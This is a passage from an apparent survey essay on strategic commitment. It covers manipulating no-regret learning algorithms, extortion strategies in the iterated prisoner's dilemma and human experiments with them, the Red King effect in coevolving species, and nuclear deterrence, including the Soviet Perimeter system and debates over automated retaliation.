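A learner can protect itself by meeting a stricter standard. *Swap regret* measures how much more the learner would have earned by following a rule such as "whenever you played Right, play Mid instead". In the 1,000-round example, that rule would have gained about 490 points. For a *no-swap-regret* learner, the gain from every such rule grows more slowly than *T*, so the learner can't stay on Right for the whole second half. Algorithm designers can build such a learner from an ordinary no-regret algorithm.

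Deng and colleagues proved that a leader facing such a learner gets no more than the leader's value per round, apart from a vanishing error. The learner played each of its frequent actions against some mixture of the leader's actions, given by how often the leader chose each one in those rounds. Each frequent action must be close to a best response to its mixture, or the learner would have done better by swapping it for another. The leader could then have committed to that same mixture and got the same reply, so the leader can't have averaged much more than its value in those rounds.

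The cap holds for every no-regret learner in constant-sum games, and also whenever the learner has only two actions. With two actions, replacing every L with R is the same as playing R throughout, and ordinary regret already compares the learner's result with that. In the game with U and D, the leader therefore can't get more than about 2.5 a round against a no-regret learner, however it schedules its moves, although one cell gives it 3.

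The protection may take a long time to take effect, because the leader's average payoff can fall towards the leader's value very slowly, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes. The paper adds that the guarantee does not extend to games with private information or several moves in sequence unless the learner satisfies stronger conditions.

### Planning the best timetable

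Deng and colleagues described the leader's task against a mean-based learner as steering. The learner's running totals, one for each action, are the coordinates of a point. Each of the leader's actions moves the point in a certain direction, and the learner's reply depends on the region the point is in. Deng and colleagues left open how to find the most profitable route.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that this is hard in general, even for a leader that knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact updating rule. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a payoff within a fixed amount per round of the best timetable's. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman proved a similar result in 2025 for multiplicative weights and leaders restricted to single actions. The newer proof covers leaders that can mix actions and a broad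 class of mean-based learners.

The proof uses games in which the leader chooses among many options. The leader first spends rounds "activating" an option, which raises the learner's total for a reply that is valuable to the leader. The leader then "harvests" the option, earning a payoff each round while that total falls again. Some pairs of options are incompatible, and if the leader activates both, the learner turns to an alarm action that gives the leader nothing. The leader therefore wants to activate as many compatible options as possible, and finding a large set of them is a well-known hard problem.

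These are worst cases, with exactly tuned payoffs and a number of actions that grows with the length of the game. A profitable timetable can be obvious, as in the small game with Top and Bottom. A leader that knows the payoffs can still compute its best fixed commitment efficiently, so the difficulty is only in earning more than that commitment would.

### Choosing whether to learn

If one player can gain by refusing to learn, two learners may not be a stable pair. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) studied a setting where both players choose an algorithm at the start and then let it run. Two no-swap-regret learners end up, on average, at a correlated equilibrium. If one player switches to its best fixed strategy, it gets its leader's value instead. Ties aside, a pair of no-swap-regret learners can therefore be stable only if some correlated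 equilibrium gives both players their leader's values at once.

Chicken fails this test because each driver would need 3.5, or 7 in total, and no cell in the table adds up to more than 6. Whatever two such learners settle on, at least one would do better by switching to Bully, provided the other keeps learning. If both switch, they collide in every round.

Brown and colleagues also proved that at least one player gains by switching in almost every game that has no equilibrium in single actions, the main exception being zero-sum games. The result applies to the patrol example from the previous section. If the guards and the attacker both used no-swap-regret algorithms, the guards would lose 0.83 a round on average, and they could bring that close to 0.67 by committing to a fixed roster.

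A stronger guarantee is not always better for the learner. In some games, a player facing a no-swap-regret opponent can gain, and never loses, by using an algorithm that guarantees only low ordinary regret. A player choosing an algorithm therefore has to balance protection from a manipulative leader with possible gains against an opponent that is also learning.

### When the leader doesn't know the payoffs

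So far the leader has known the learner's payoffs. A leader that doesn't know them must infer them from the learner's replies, and the learner's memory can make this difficult. Brown and colleagues constructed games in which a leader can learn its best commitment in a reasonable number of rounds against any no-swap-regret learner, but needs exponentially many against a certain mean-based learner. That learner responds to the whole history and plays safe actions while the history is mixed. To see its reply to a new strategy, the leader must play that strategy long enough to outweigh everything that came before. If each test has to last as long as all earlier play combined, 20 tests take about a million rounds. The slow memory that an informed leader can exploit thus protects the learner from an uninformed one, a protection that learners lack if they adapt quickly to recent play.

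A learner can also hide its payoffs deliberately. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) proved that a leader that knows only that its opponent has no regret can't in general steer it to the leader's value. They gave two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Even if the leader knows it is playing one of these two games, for any algorithm it uses there is a no-regret learner that makes it fall short of that value by a fixed amount per round in at least one of them.

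A no-regret learner can mislead its opponent for a while because its regret only has to grow more slowly than *T*. In a million rounds of Chicken, for example, Row might hold for 100 rounds to find out whether Column would rather crash than yield. A Column with ordinary preferences can hold throughout the test and give up only 50 points, which is negligible over a million rounds. If this convinces Row to yield from then on, Column gets 3.5 a round. Row could run a test so long that an ordinary Column could not hold throughout it and still be a no-regret learner, but Row would then suffer a long series of collisions if Column really did prefer to crash.

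The leader can recover its advantage if it knows more about how the learner updates. Zhang and colleagues show that the leader then needs only a reasonably accurate estimate of the learner's payoffs, as long as the share of the game spent getting it shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer. The leader then commits to a strategy with a safety margin for errors in the estimate. They work this out for a learner that has two actions and improves its payoff at every step, and for one that uses a particular standard algorithm whose settings the leader knows.

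Not knowing the follower's payoffs can hurt the leader even if the follower isn't hiding anything. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi et al., 2026) considers a leader who, in each round, faces a follower who has randomly drawn payoffs and best-responds to the leader's commitment. If the leader knows nothing about the possible payoffs and sees only the follower's actions, no algorithm can guarantee that the leader's average shortfall from the best commitment will shrink to zero. An algorithm can guarantee this if the leader also learns the follower's payoffs after each round.

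### Several learners at once

The guarantee for fixed strategies also fails when the leader faces more than one learner. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners get 1 each if they coordinate and 0 otherwise. They can coordinate in two ways, one of which gives the leader 1 and the other 0. If they start with the one that gives the leader 0, neither has any reason to change, so the leader gets 0 forever.

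That leader's value of 1 assumed that the followers would pick the equilibrium it preferred. D'Andrea's other example shows that a leader can fall short of its value even when it doesn't matter which equilibrium the followers pick. Every equilibrium among the followers gives the leader 0, but two no-regret learners can fall into a three-round cycle in which they coordinate one way, then the other, and then fail to coordinate. The leader gets −1 when they fail, so it averages −1/3.

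The leader has only one action in both examples, so it can't influence the learners. The examples disprove the general guarantee, but they don't show how often a leader with more than one action would fall short of it. D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee for learners that meet a standard closely related to no swap regret. Against them, the leader can count on about as much per round as it would get from its best commitment if the learners then settled on the correlated equilibrium that was worst for it.

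## Unyielding strategies against people and evolving populations

Researchers have studied unyielding strategies against people and evolving species. A learning program that follows its own payoffs ends up giving way to a fixed opponent, but people have other motives as well, and some would rather lose money than give in to a bully. Natural selection adjusts evolving species to each other much as an updating rule adjusts a program, even though species have no motives.

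### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier sections, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 5 while the other gets 0. Theorists generally assumed that no simple strategy in the repeated game could force an unfair split on the other player. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such strategies exist. They look back only one round, and in a long game they enforce this relation between the two average scores, whatever the opponent does:

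extortioner's score − 1 = χ × (opponent's score − 1)

Mutual defection gives each player 1 point. The extortioner chooses the extortion factor, χ. If χ is 3, the extortioner gains three points above 1 for every point the opponent gains above 1.

For one strategy with a factor of 3, the second column gives the extortioner's probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round.

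| Previous round | Chance of cooperating now | Change from previous round | Extortioner's gain over 1, minus three times the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 |

The third column compares the new chance of cooperating with what the extortioner has just done, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. Every number in the last column is 26 times its neighbour in the third, so the last column averages zero too. The extortioner's average gain over 1 is therefore exactly three times the opponent's. (Press and Dyson derived the relation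 from a determinant that vanishes, so the literature calls these *zero-determinant strategies*.)

An opponent who always defects soon gets stuck in mutual defection, and both players average 1. If the opponent cooperates at random half the time, the extortioner averages 2.56 and the opponent 1.52. If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and the averages are 3.73 and 1.91. So an opponent who adjusts its play to raise its own score moves towards full cooperation. Compared with mutual defection, full cooperation raises the opponent's average by 0.91 and the extortioner's by 2.73.

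Press and Dyson simulated such an opponent against a player using an extortion factor of 5. The opponent changed its strategy in small steps, each of which raised its own score. In all ten runs they plotted, the extortioner reached its maximum score of 3.94, while the opponent ended with 1.59. They had no proof that small steps always lead to the extortioner's maximum, but they did prove that neither a longer memory nor changing strategy quickly helps the opponent.

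As χ grows, the extortioner's best score approaches 13/3, the same ceiling as for a leader who announces a whole algorithm in advance, but the opponent's reward for cooperating shrinks towards zero. Setting χ to 1 gives fair strategies, including tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

An opponent who realises that the extortioner could change her strategy can instead refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms, though this lowers both players' payoffs in the meantime. Press and Dyson compare this to an *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if the extortioner might respond. If she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", in their phrase, refusing lowers the opponent's payoff without winning better terms.

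### When people refuse

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested this on 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, earning ten euro cents per point. Two of the programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous, meaning that they also tied the two scores together but never left the program ahead of the student. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program.

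All four programs gave a student who wanted money a reason to cooperate in every round. If the students had done so, the strong extortioner would have averaged about 37 cents a round in a long game, compared with 30 cents for either generous program. The table shows what the programs earned.

| Program | Students | Program's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 19.2 cents |
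| Mild extortion | 14 | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 23.7 cents |

Both extortioners earned more than the students they faced, as the theory guarantees, but less than the generous programs. Students cooperated in only 34.2 per cent of rounds against extortioners, compared with 67.7 per cent against generous programs. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten. Against extortioners it rose from 30.3 to 39.7 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing a generous program.

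Against the strong extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 per cent less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues describe this refusal to cooperate as costly punishment. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. The most profitable behaviour for a student also led to equal earnings with a generous program, but to the most unequal earnings with an extortioner.

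A less deliberate habit, copying the opponent's last move, could produce some of the same behaviour. The students cooperated 81.1 per cent of the time after their opponent had cooperated, and 22 per cent of the time otherwise. The extortionate programs opened with defection and never cooperated after a round of mutual defection, so a student who copied their last move would eventually get stuck in mutual defection. The generous programs opened with cooperation and sometimes tried it again after mutual defection. A student with no wish to punish anyone could therefore have cooperated much less with an extortionate program than with a generous one. The experiment can't show how much of the gap came from copying and how much from resentment.

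### When people give in

Wang and colleagues reported the opposite ranking in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016). They also paired people with extortionate and generous programs, but the games were longer and the participants knew they were playing a computer. Once the participants learned the game, they cooperated about as often with the extortionate programs as with the generous ones. The extortionate programs then earned more, and over half of them eventually averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

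Both changes favour the extortioner. A longer game gives people time to discover that they earn more by cooperating, even when the other side cooperates less. People who know the opponent is a program also have much less reason to refuse, since they can't teach it a lesson, have little hope that a fixed program will offer better terms, and aren't giving another person the larger share. But the experiment differed from the German one in both respects, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of time from that of knowledge. The programs in the German experiment were fully committed to their strategies, but the students had no way to know that.

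People do try to extort each other, but D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that participants succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion just destroyed cooperation. This fits the theory of commitment. In the worked example above, the extortioner gets 3.73 against someone who always cooperates, but could get 5 by always defecting. Unlike a program with a fixed strategy, a person might switch to defecting, and the victim has to allow for that.

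Outside rewards can keep a human extortioner from backing down. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) describes a 49-round game with a 10-euro bonus for competitive players. Not counting the bonus, extortioners earned less than generous players in games with no bonus, because their partners defected in reply, even though this reduced their own earnings. The extortioners still didn't become more cooperative, and the bonus more than covered their losses. The bonus worked rather like the house buyer's bet in Schelling's example, since money from a third party made holding out worthwhile.

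Power over the other player also helps. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), one player could replace another during the game. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 behaved as extortioners. They cooperated in 37.1 per cent of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59.2 per cent. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents a round and their partners 16.1, while powerful players who didn't extort averaged 22.1. But the researchers classified players by how they had behaved, so some of the difference may reflect which players happened to have compliant partners.

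A group can also appoint a representative to be unyielding on its behalf. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski and colleagues had subgroups elect representatives for a game in which everyone's contributions counted towards a shared target. Voters favoured representatives who behaved like extortioners, inducing the others to contribute while holding back themselves.

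### The Red King effect

An extortioner doesn't have to be completely rigid. Hilbe and colleagues note that in models of adapting players, extortioners also have an advantage if they change strategy more slowly than their opponents. Biologists had already found a similar advantage to changing slowly in species that cooperate.

When species are enemies, biologists usually expect fast evolution to help. A host species has to keep developing new defences against a parasite that keeps finding ways round them. This is called the *Red Queen effect*, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) argued that slow evolution can help instead in a *mutualism*, a relationship that benefits both species, because the species that evolves more slowly is likely to get the larger share of the benefits. In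 a companion chapter, they explain this as a form of bargaining in which slow evolution keeps a species from changing course quickly, so that it can commit to threats.

The model is a game of Chicken between two populations, with payoffs that follow *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2012). An individual yields by providing a benefit that both sides enjoy, or holds by leaving the other to provide it. The benefit is worth 2 to each side. Providing it subtracts 1 from the yielder's payoff, or 0.5 from each if both yield.

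| | Species 2 yields | Species 2 holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Species 1 yields** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 |
| **Species 1 holds** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each individual meets a random member of the other species. Let *x* be the fraction of yielders in species 1 and *y* the fraction in species 2. In species 1, a yielder averages 1.5*y* + 1(1 − *y*) = 1 + 0.5*y*, and a holder averages 2*y*. Yielding therefore does better when *y* is below two-thirds, and holding when it is above. The same is true of species 2, with *x* in place of *y*.

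Whichever behaviour earns more leaves more offspring and spreads. The standard equations for this are:

- d*x*/d*t* = *r*₁ *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − 1.5*y*)
- d*y*/d*t* = *r*₂ *y*(1 − *y*)(1 − 1.5*x*)

The last factor in each line is the advantage of yielding over holding, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the speeds at which the species evolve. One species always ends up holding and the other yielding, except from a few exactly balanced starting points. If species 1 is the slow one, the outcome depends on where the two populations start.

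If yielders start as less than two-thirds of each species, yielding spreads in both. The fast species usually passes two-thirds first. Holding then does better in the slow species, so its yielders start to disappear. As the fast species meets more holders, yielding spreads until all its members yield.

If both species start with more than two-thirds yielders, holding spreads in both, and evolving faster becomes an advantage. The faster species usually drops below two-thirds first, which makes yielding the better behaviour in the slower one. If one species starts above two-thirds and the other below, the one with more yielders ends up yielding completely, however fast each evolves.

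Plotting every pair of starting fractions as a point in a square with sides of length 1 shows how much speed matters. The region where both species start below two-thirds favours the slow species and has an area of 4/9. The region where both start above two-thirds favours the fast species and has an area of 1/9. The remaining 4/9 is split equally between them. At equal speeds, each species gets its preferred outcome from half the square. Gokhale and Traulsen use a fast species that evolves eight times as quickly as the slow one. Solving the equations for that gap shows that the slow species gets its preferred outcome from about 60 per cent of the square, and a larger gap can't raise its share above two-thirds.

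The effect on a particular starting point can be much larger. Suppose 40 per cent of the slow species yields at the start. At equal speeds, that species gets its way only if more than 40 per cent of the other species yields, but with the eightfold gap in speed, about 7 per cent is enough.

These percentages assume that every starting point is equally likely, which may not be true in nature. Two species that have barely begun to cooperate would start near the corner where evolving slowly helps, while two that are already generous to each other would start near the opposite corner, where it hurts.

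### When the fast species gains

The slow species has the advantage in this game because the balance point, two-thirds, is above one half, which makes the lower region larger than the upper one. In Littman and Stone's version of Chicken, the balance point is one half, so the two regions are the same size and a difference in speed favours neither species over the whole square.

The payoff for mutual yielding determines which case applies. If that payoff is *k* instead of 1.5 and the others stay the same, the balance point is 1/(3 − *k*), which is above one half only when *k* is greater than 1. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, point out that Bergstrom and Lachmann's result reverses when *k* is below 1. The pair then does worst when both species do the same thing, as when two partners need to take on different tasks. In this case, the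 faster species gains over the whole square.

Larger groups can also reverse the effect. Gokhale and Traulsen's example is a butterfly larva that feeds several ants in return for protection. When one yielder can provide the benefit for a whole group, holding is the better choice unless almost everyone else holds too. With groups of 20, the balance point falls from two-thirds to 0.063. The region that favours the slow species almost vanishes, and with the same eightfold gap in speed, most starting points lead to the outcome the fast species prefers.

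Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, added a reward that grows with the number of cooperators. In a large group this makes cooperation more attractive and raises the balance point again. If the reward is big enough and equal for both species, the slower species regains the advantage. Unequal rewards or unequal numbers of partners can shift the advantage either way, and can even lead to unequal benefits when both species evolve at the same speed.

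All these models assume infinite populations with no new mutations, so the starting point permanently decides the outcome. Veller and colleagues studied finite populations, in which a rare mutation can occasionally switch the pair from one arrangement to the other. Their model behaves much like the equations above in the short run, but in the long run the starting point stops mattering and it becomes important why a species evolves slowly.

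In a game like the Chicken table, a species that evolves slowly because it has long generations gains an advantage in the short run but loses it in the long run. If it evolves slowly because selection on it is weak or its population is small, the short-run advantage becomes a long-run disadvantage. When *k* is small, weak selection instead hurts at first and helps later. Veller and colleagues derived the long-run results for infrequent mutations and got the short-run results from simulations with particular settings. Still, these results weaken the comparison with commitment. A driver without a steering wheel gains because the other driver can never outwait him, but in this model a slow species in a Chicken-like game can lose its advantage if the relationship lasts long enough.

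### A test in lichens

There is little evidence from real species. Ametrano, Lumbsch and colleagues (2022), in *Should we hail the Red King?*, looked for slow evolution in lichens, which are partnerships between a fungus and algae or photosynthetic bacteria. They compared eight species of lichen-forming fungi with related fungi that live without such partners, using about 2,000 protein-coding genes in each of two groups of fungi that began forming lichens independently.

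The lichen fungi had evolved more slowly in every comparison. In the first group, the typical gene had accumulated 0.57 changes per site, about 19 per cent fewer than the 0.70 in the relatives. Between 13 and 26 per cent of genes went against the trend. Ametrano and colleagues think lichen fungi most likely evolve slowly because they grow slowly and have long generations. In Veller and colleagues' model, that kind of slowness brings no lasting advantage.

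The Red King effect concerns how fast two partners evolve relative to each other and how they divide the benefits. The lichen study measured neither, since it compared fungi with other fungi and had no data on what each partner gains. Ametrano and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment that compared the partners' rates of evolution. In the lichen it examined, the fungus's ribosomal DNA had evolved faster than the alga's.

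## Deterrence by a response fixed in advance

Governments have deliberately made their own future behaviour hard to change, especially their response to an attack. The aim is *deterrence*, which means keeping someone from acting by threatening to leave them worse off if they do.

Some threats need no commitment. A firm that warns a competitor it will match any price cut is describing what it would do anyway. Schelling was more interested in threats that the threatener would have no reason to carry out, such as answering a small encroachment with massive retaliation. In his view, such a threat works only if the other side is credulous, unless the threatener has given up the choice beforehand or changed its own incentives so that it would want to carry out the threat.

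### The deterrence game

A game with two moves captures the argument. An attacker decides whether to attack. If it does, a defender decides whether to retaliate.

| Outcome | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | 1 | −2 |
| Attack, retaliation | −9 | −10 |

We can solve the game by starting with the last move. After an attack, retaliating would lower the defender's payoff from −2 to −10, so the defender does nothing. The attacker foresees this and attacks, because attacking yields a payoff of 1 and not attacking yields 0.

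Now suppose the defender can visibly bind itself to retaliate before the attacker moves. Attacking would then give the attacker −9, so it does not attack and both sides get 0. The defender is 2 better off because it gave up the option of not retaliating, which it would have preferred after an attack.

Simply announcing a plan to retaliate doesn't achieve this, although the definition of Nash equilibrium seems to allow it. If the defender plans to retaliate and the attacker plans not to attack, neither gains by changing its plan, because the defender never has to retaliate. Solving the game backwards rules out this equilibrium, since the defender wouldn't choose to retaliate once attacked.

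A threat may deter an attacker who doubts it will be carried out, if the threatened harm is large enough. If an attack gains 1 without retaliation and loses 9 with it, and the attacker puts the probability of retaliation at *p*, the attack is worth (1 − *p*) − 9*p* = 1 − 10*p* on average, which is negative once *p* is above 0.1. Schelling thought a threat could be too large only if its size made it hard to believe.

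Binding leaves the defender worse off when deterrence fails. Suppose the attack comes anyway with probability *q*, perhaps because the attacker has misread the signs or has already bound itself to attack. The bound defender loses 10*q* on average, while the unbound one loses 2 for certain, so binding is worthwhile only if *q* is below one in five.

### Ways of giving up the choice

Schelling borrowed the idea of the "last clear chance" from accident law, where one party may lose the ability to prevent a collision before the other does. Someone who commits to a threat leaves the last clear chance to the other side. An army does this when it burns the bridge behind it, because the enemy can then no longer hope that it will retreat. Schelling's own example is a man who visibly carries explosives that are bound to go off if anyone assaults him, and who may deter an assault much better than if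 he kept control of them.

A *tripwire force* is a small contingent stationed where an attack would have to hit it, unable to stop the attack or escape. Schelling wrote that the acknowledged purpose of American troops in Europe was to convince the Soviet Union that a war there would involve the United States, whether or not the Soviets thought the United States wanted to be involved. He borrowed the journalist Walter Lippmann's comparison with a jeweller's plate-glass window, which anyone can break, but not without causing an uproar. A tripwire leaves more choice than a burned bridge, because the government can still decide how to respond to the soldiers' deaths. The deaths make doing nothing worse for the defender, and in the game above the defender's payoff from doing nothing would have to fall by more than 8 before retaliation became the better choice.

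A threatener can also hand the decision to someone with different motives. After a car accident, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. An agent who is paid only for carrying out the threat, and who bears none of the further losses, would be even more convincing. Schelling suggested viewing mutual defence treaties between strong and weak countries similarly, as a way for the strong country to surrender "an embarrassing freedom of choice". The time lock on a bank vault takes people out of the decision altogether, so a robber gains nothing by threatening the manager, who can't open the door.

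Reputation is the most widely available means of commitment, and often the weakest. A union that bargains with many employers can argue that a concession to one would hurt it in all its other negotiations, but an employer with a single plant has no comparable argument. National leaders can make public statements that stir up opinion against any compromise. Political scientists call the political damage that a leader then suffers at home for backing down an *audience cost*. The method works only if the audience knows both the original position and the final outcome. Schelling also warned that it can leave a government stuck with a demand that the other side cannot meet.

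All these threats need clear terms. Once the attack has happened, both sides would be better off if the threat were not carried out, so any loophole the attacker can see in advance makes the threat less credible. Schelling therefore advised threateners to leave little room for judgement and to attach threats to visible acts, even arbitrary ones, such as carrying weapons rather than using them. An opponent may still advance in steps, each too small to justify the punishment. The threatener can respond by splitting the punishment into small steps as well. A donor's threat to cut aid slightly after each small misuse of funds is more credible than a threat to end the whole programme, and making the first few cuts makes the later ones more credible.

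### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling argued that a threatener must usually say it *will* act, because saying it *may* act admits that it still has a choice. He made an exception for dangers that neither side fully controls. Suppose a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver. The driver floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver doesn't want to crash, but at that speed he might anyway. If the car were safe below sixty and certain to skid off the road at sixty, he would never choose to reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know it.

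International crises can carry the same kind of risk. Forces go on alert, tempers shorten, leaders have less time to decide, and a false alarm becomes more dangerous. A limited war can grow into a general one without anyone deciding that it should. On this view, American troops in Europe were more like a row of tripwires than a single one, and the daily chance of general war would rise as the Soviet army crossed each wire. An attacker who crosses the first wire unharmed has little reason to feel safer about the second, because he may just have been lucky.

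Schelling also considered the risk that a threat is carried out without provocation. He assumed that this risk grows with the strength of the threat, as a dog quicker to bite intruders will also bite more passers-by. In the deterrence game, suppose that war is a tenth as likely without an attack as with one, and that an accidental war is as bad as a deliberate one. A mechanism certain to retaliate would then start an accidental war 10 per cent of the time, giving the defender an average loss of 1. A mechanism that leads to war after only 12 per cent of attacks would start one by accident 1.2 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 0.12. This weaker threat still deters, since the attacker averages −0.20 by attacking and about −0.11 by holding back.

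If accidents were three times as common, the defender would lose 3 on average under the certain mechanism, more than it would lose from the attack the mechanism is supposed to prevent. A mechanism that leads to war after 15 per cent of attacks would still deter, with an average loss of 0.45.

Under full automation, the response is certain once triggered, and nobody can call it back. When a threat leaves something to chance, both sides can keep trying to avoid war, and the opponent can lower the danger by pulling back. If the threat fails and the opponent attacks, the defender also loses less, about 3 on average with the 12 per cent mechanism compared with 10 under full automation.

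### The doomsday machine and Perimeter

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a computer, linked to sensors around the country, that would destroy all human life if it detected a set number of nuclear explosions. An attacker could not hope that the defender would decide against retaliating. Kahn still thought such a machine unacceptable, because a single failure would kill everyone and nobody could intervene.

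The nearest thing to it that any government is known to have built is the Soviet system Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair described it from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials corroborated key details. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, it works like this:

1. In a crisis, the general staff, the country's highest military body, sends a radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station can then act on its own.
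2. Equipment at the station monitors communications with the general staff and can detect nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If contact breaks off and the equipment registers explosions, the station forms a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. The rockets launch themselves and spend about half an hour flying over the missile fields, broadcasting the order to fire. The missiles launch without any action by their local crews.

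The Soviets tested this chain on 13 November 1984. A rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

Perimeter was therefore highly automated, but it still needed people. The general staff had to activate it, and a small team at the radio station had to carry out what Blair calls "certain mechanical procedures". He doesn't say whether the team could have refused. If it could, Perimeter was partly a case of delegation to officers instructed in advance. RAND, an American research organisation, describes it as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders, which fits whether or not the team could have refused. The system may still be in use. According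 to a news report that draws on an interview with Viktor Yesin, a former head of the Russian missile forces' main staff, and is reproduced in russiandefpolicy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, Perimeter has been modernised.

Perimeter's secrecy undermined it as a deterrent. It came into service in 1985 but has been an open secret only since 1993, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. In the deterrence game, an attacker who doesn't know about the machine still compares 1 with 0 and attacks, and the machine then destroys both sides, having had no chance to prevent the war. Stanley Kubrick built the plot of his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) around this mistake.

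Secrecy matters less if the Soviets built Perimeter to restrain themselves. Two men, one of them Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces, told *Wired* magazine that they did, in an article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who receives a warning of incoming missiles may have only minutes to launch before he loses the ability to. If he trusts that retaliation will follow even if he dies, he can wait and find out whether the warning is false. This works even if the enemy doesn't know about the system. But this explanation is an insider's recollection, and it is the most flattering account of the system's purpose.

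### An automated American counterpart

The case for an American dead hand starts from the danger of a strike on the leadership. Suppose an attacker believes that destroying Washington would leave only a 5 per cent chance of retaliation. By the formula above, an attack is then worth 0.5, and deterrence fails even though thousands of American warheads have survived. An automatic system would raise the chance of retaliation. It might also relieve a president of the pressure to launch on an uncertain warning, as Yarynich claimed for Perimeter. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control.

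Blair countered that the United States already had its own version, which relied more on people and less on machines. From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national authorities and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. This arrangement already removes most of what an attacker could gain by killing the president. If it keeps the chance of retaliation at 90 per cent, an attack is worth −8 to the attacker, and a perfect machine would only lower that to −9, so the attacker would be deterred either way.

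The machine would add new ways for a war to start by mistake. RAND treats a false indication of attack from Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an unintended nuclear war, alongside a false alarm in an early-warning system and the escalation of a conventional conflict near Russia. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know, but he was sure it rose in a crisis, when the general staff would turn the system on. He also objected to the American arrangement, and wanted the president to take all nuclear forces off alert and revoke any advance authority to launch.

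A machine triggered by nuclear explosions also wouldn't respond to non-nuclear attacks, so it couldn't deter the invasion of an ally or an advance in small steps.

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association argues for the opposite kind of commitment. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), he calls on the major nuclear states to commit formally to keeping effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and to discuss automated "firebreaks" in their command systems that would block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation. Kimball sees a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgement in authorising a launch, but he notes that states have no agreed definitions and no way to hold each other to that principle.

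An automated system would add much to deterrence only if an attacker could plausibly expect to cut off the president and every officer with delegated authority at once. Otherwise it would bring a new risk of accident for very little gain.

### Tripwires and pledges in practice

A successful deterrent is hard to observe because nothing happens. The Soviet Union never invaded western Europe, but that would be true whether the American tripwire deterred it or it never meant to invade. Schelling faced the same difficulty over Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast held by the Nationalist government in Taiwan. He suggested that fear of a wider war might have deterred China and the Soviet Union there, although he also thought the United States had left its commitment to the island ambiguous. If he was right, a vague threat that left something to chance was enough, but he was inferring motives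 from an outcome.

Failed deterrence leaves better evidence than successful deterrence. In June 1945, French forces occupied a province in northern Italy and declared, publicly and clearly, that they would treat any attempt by their allies to dislodge them as a hostile act. They left anyway. In Schelling's reading, the allies avoided a confrontation by applying pressure that grew with time, much as a landlord might shut off the utilities instead of evicting a tenant by force. The French had committed themselves to resisting an assault, which the allies never launched.

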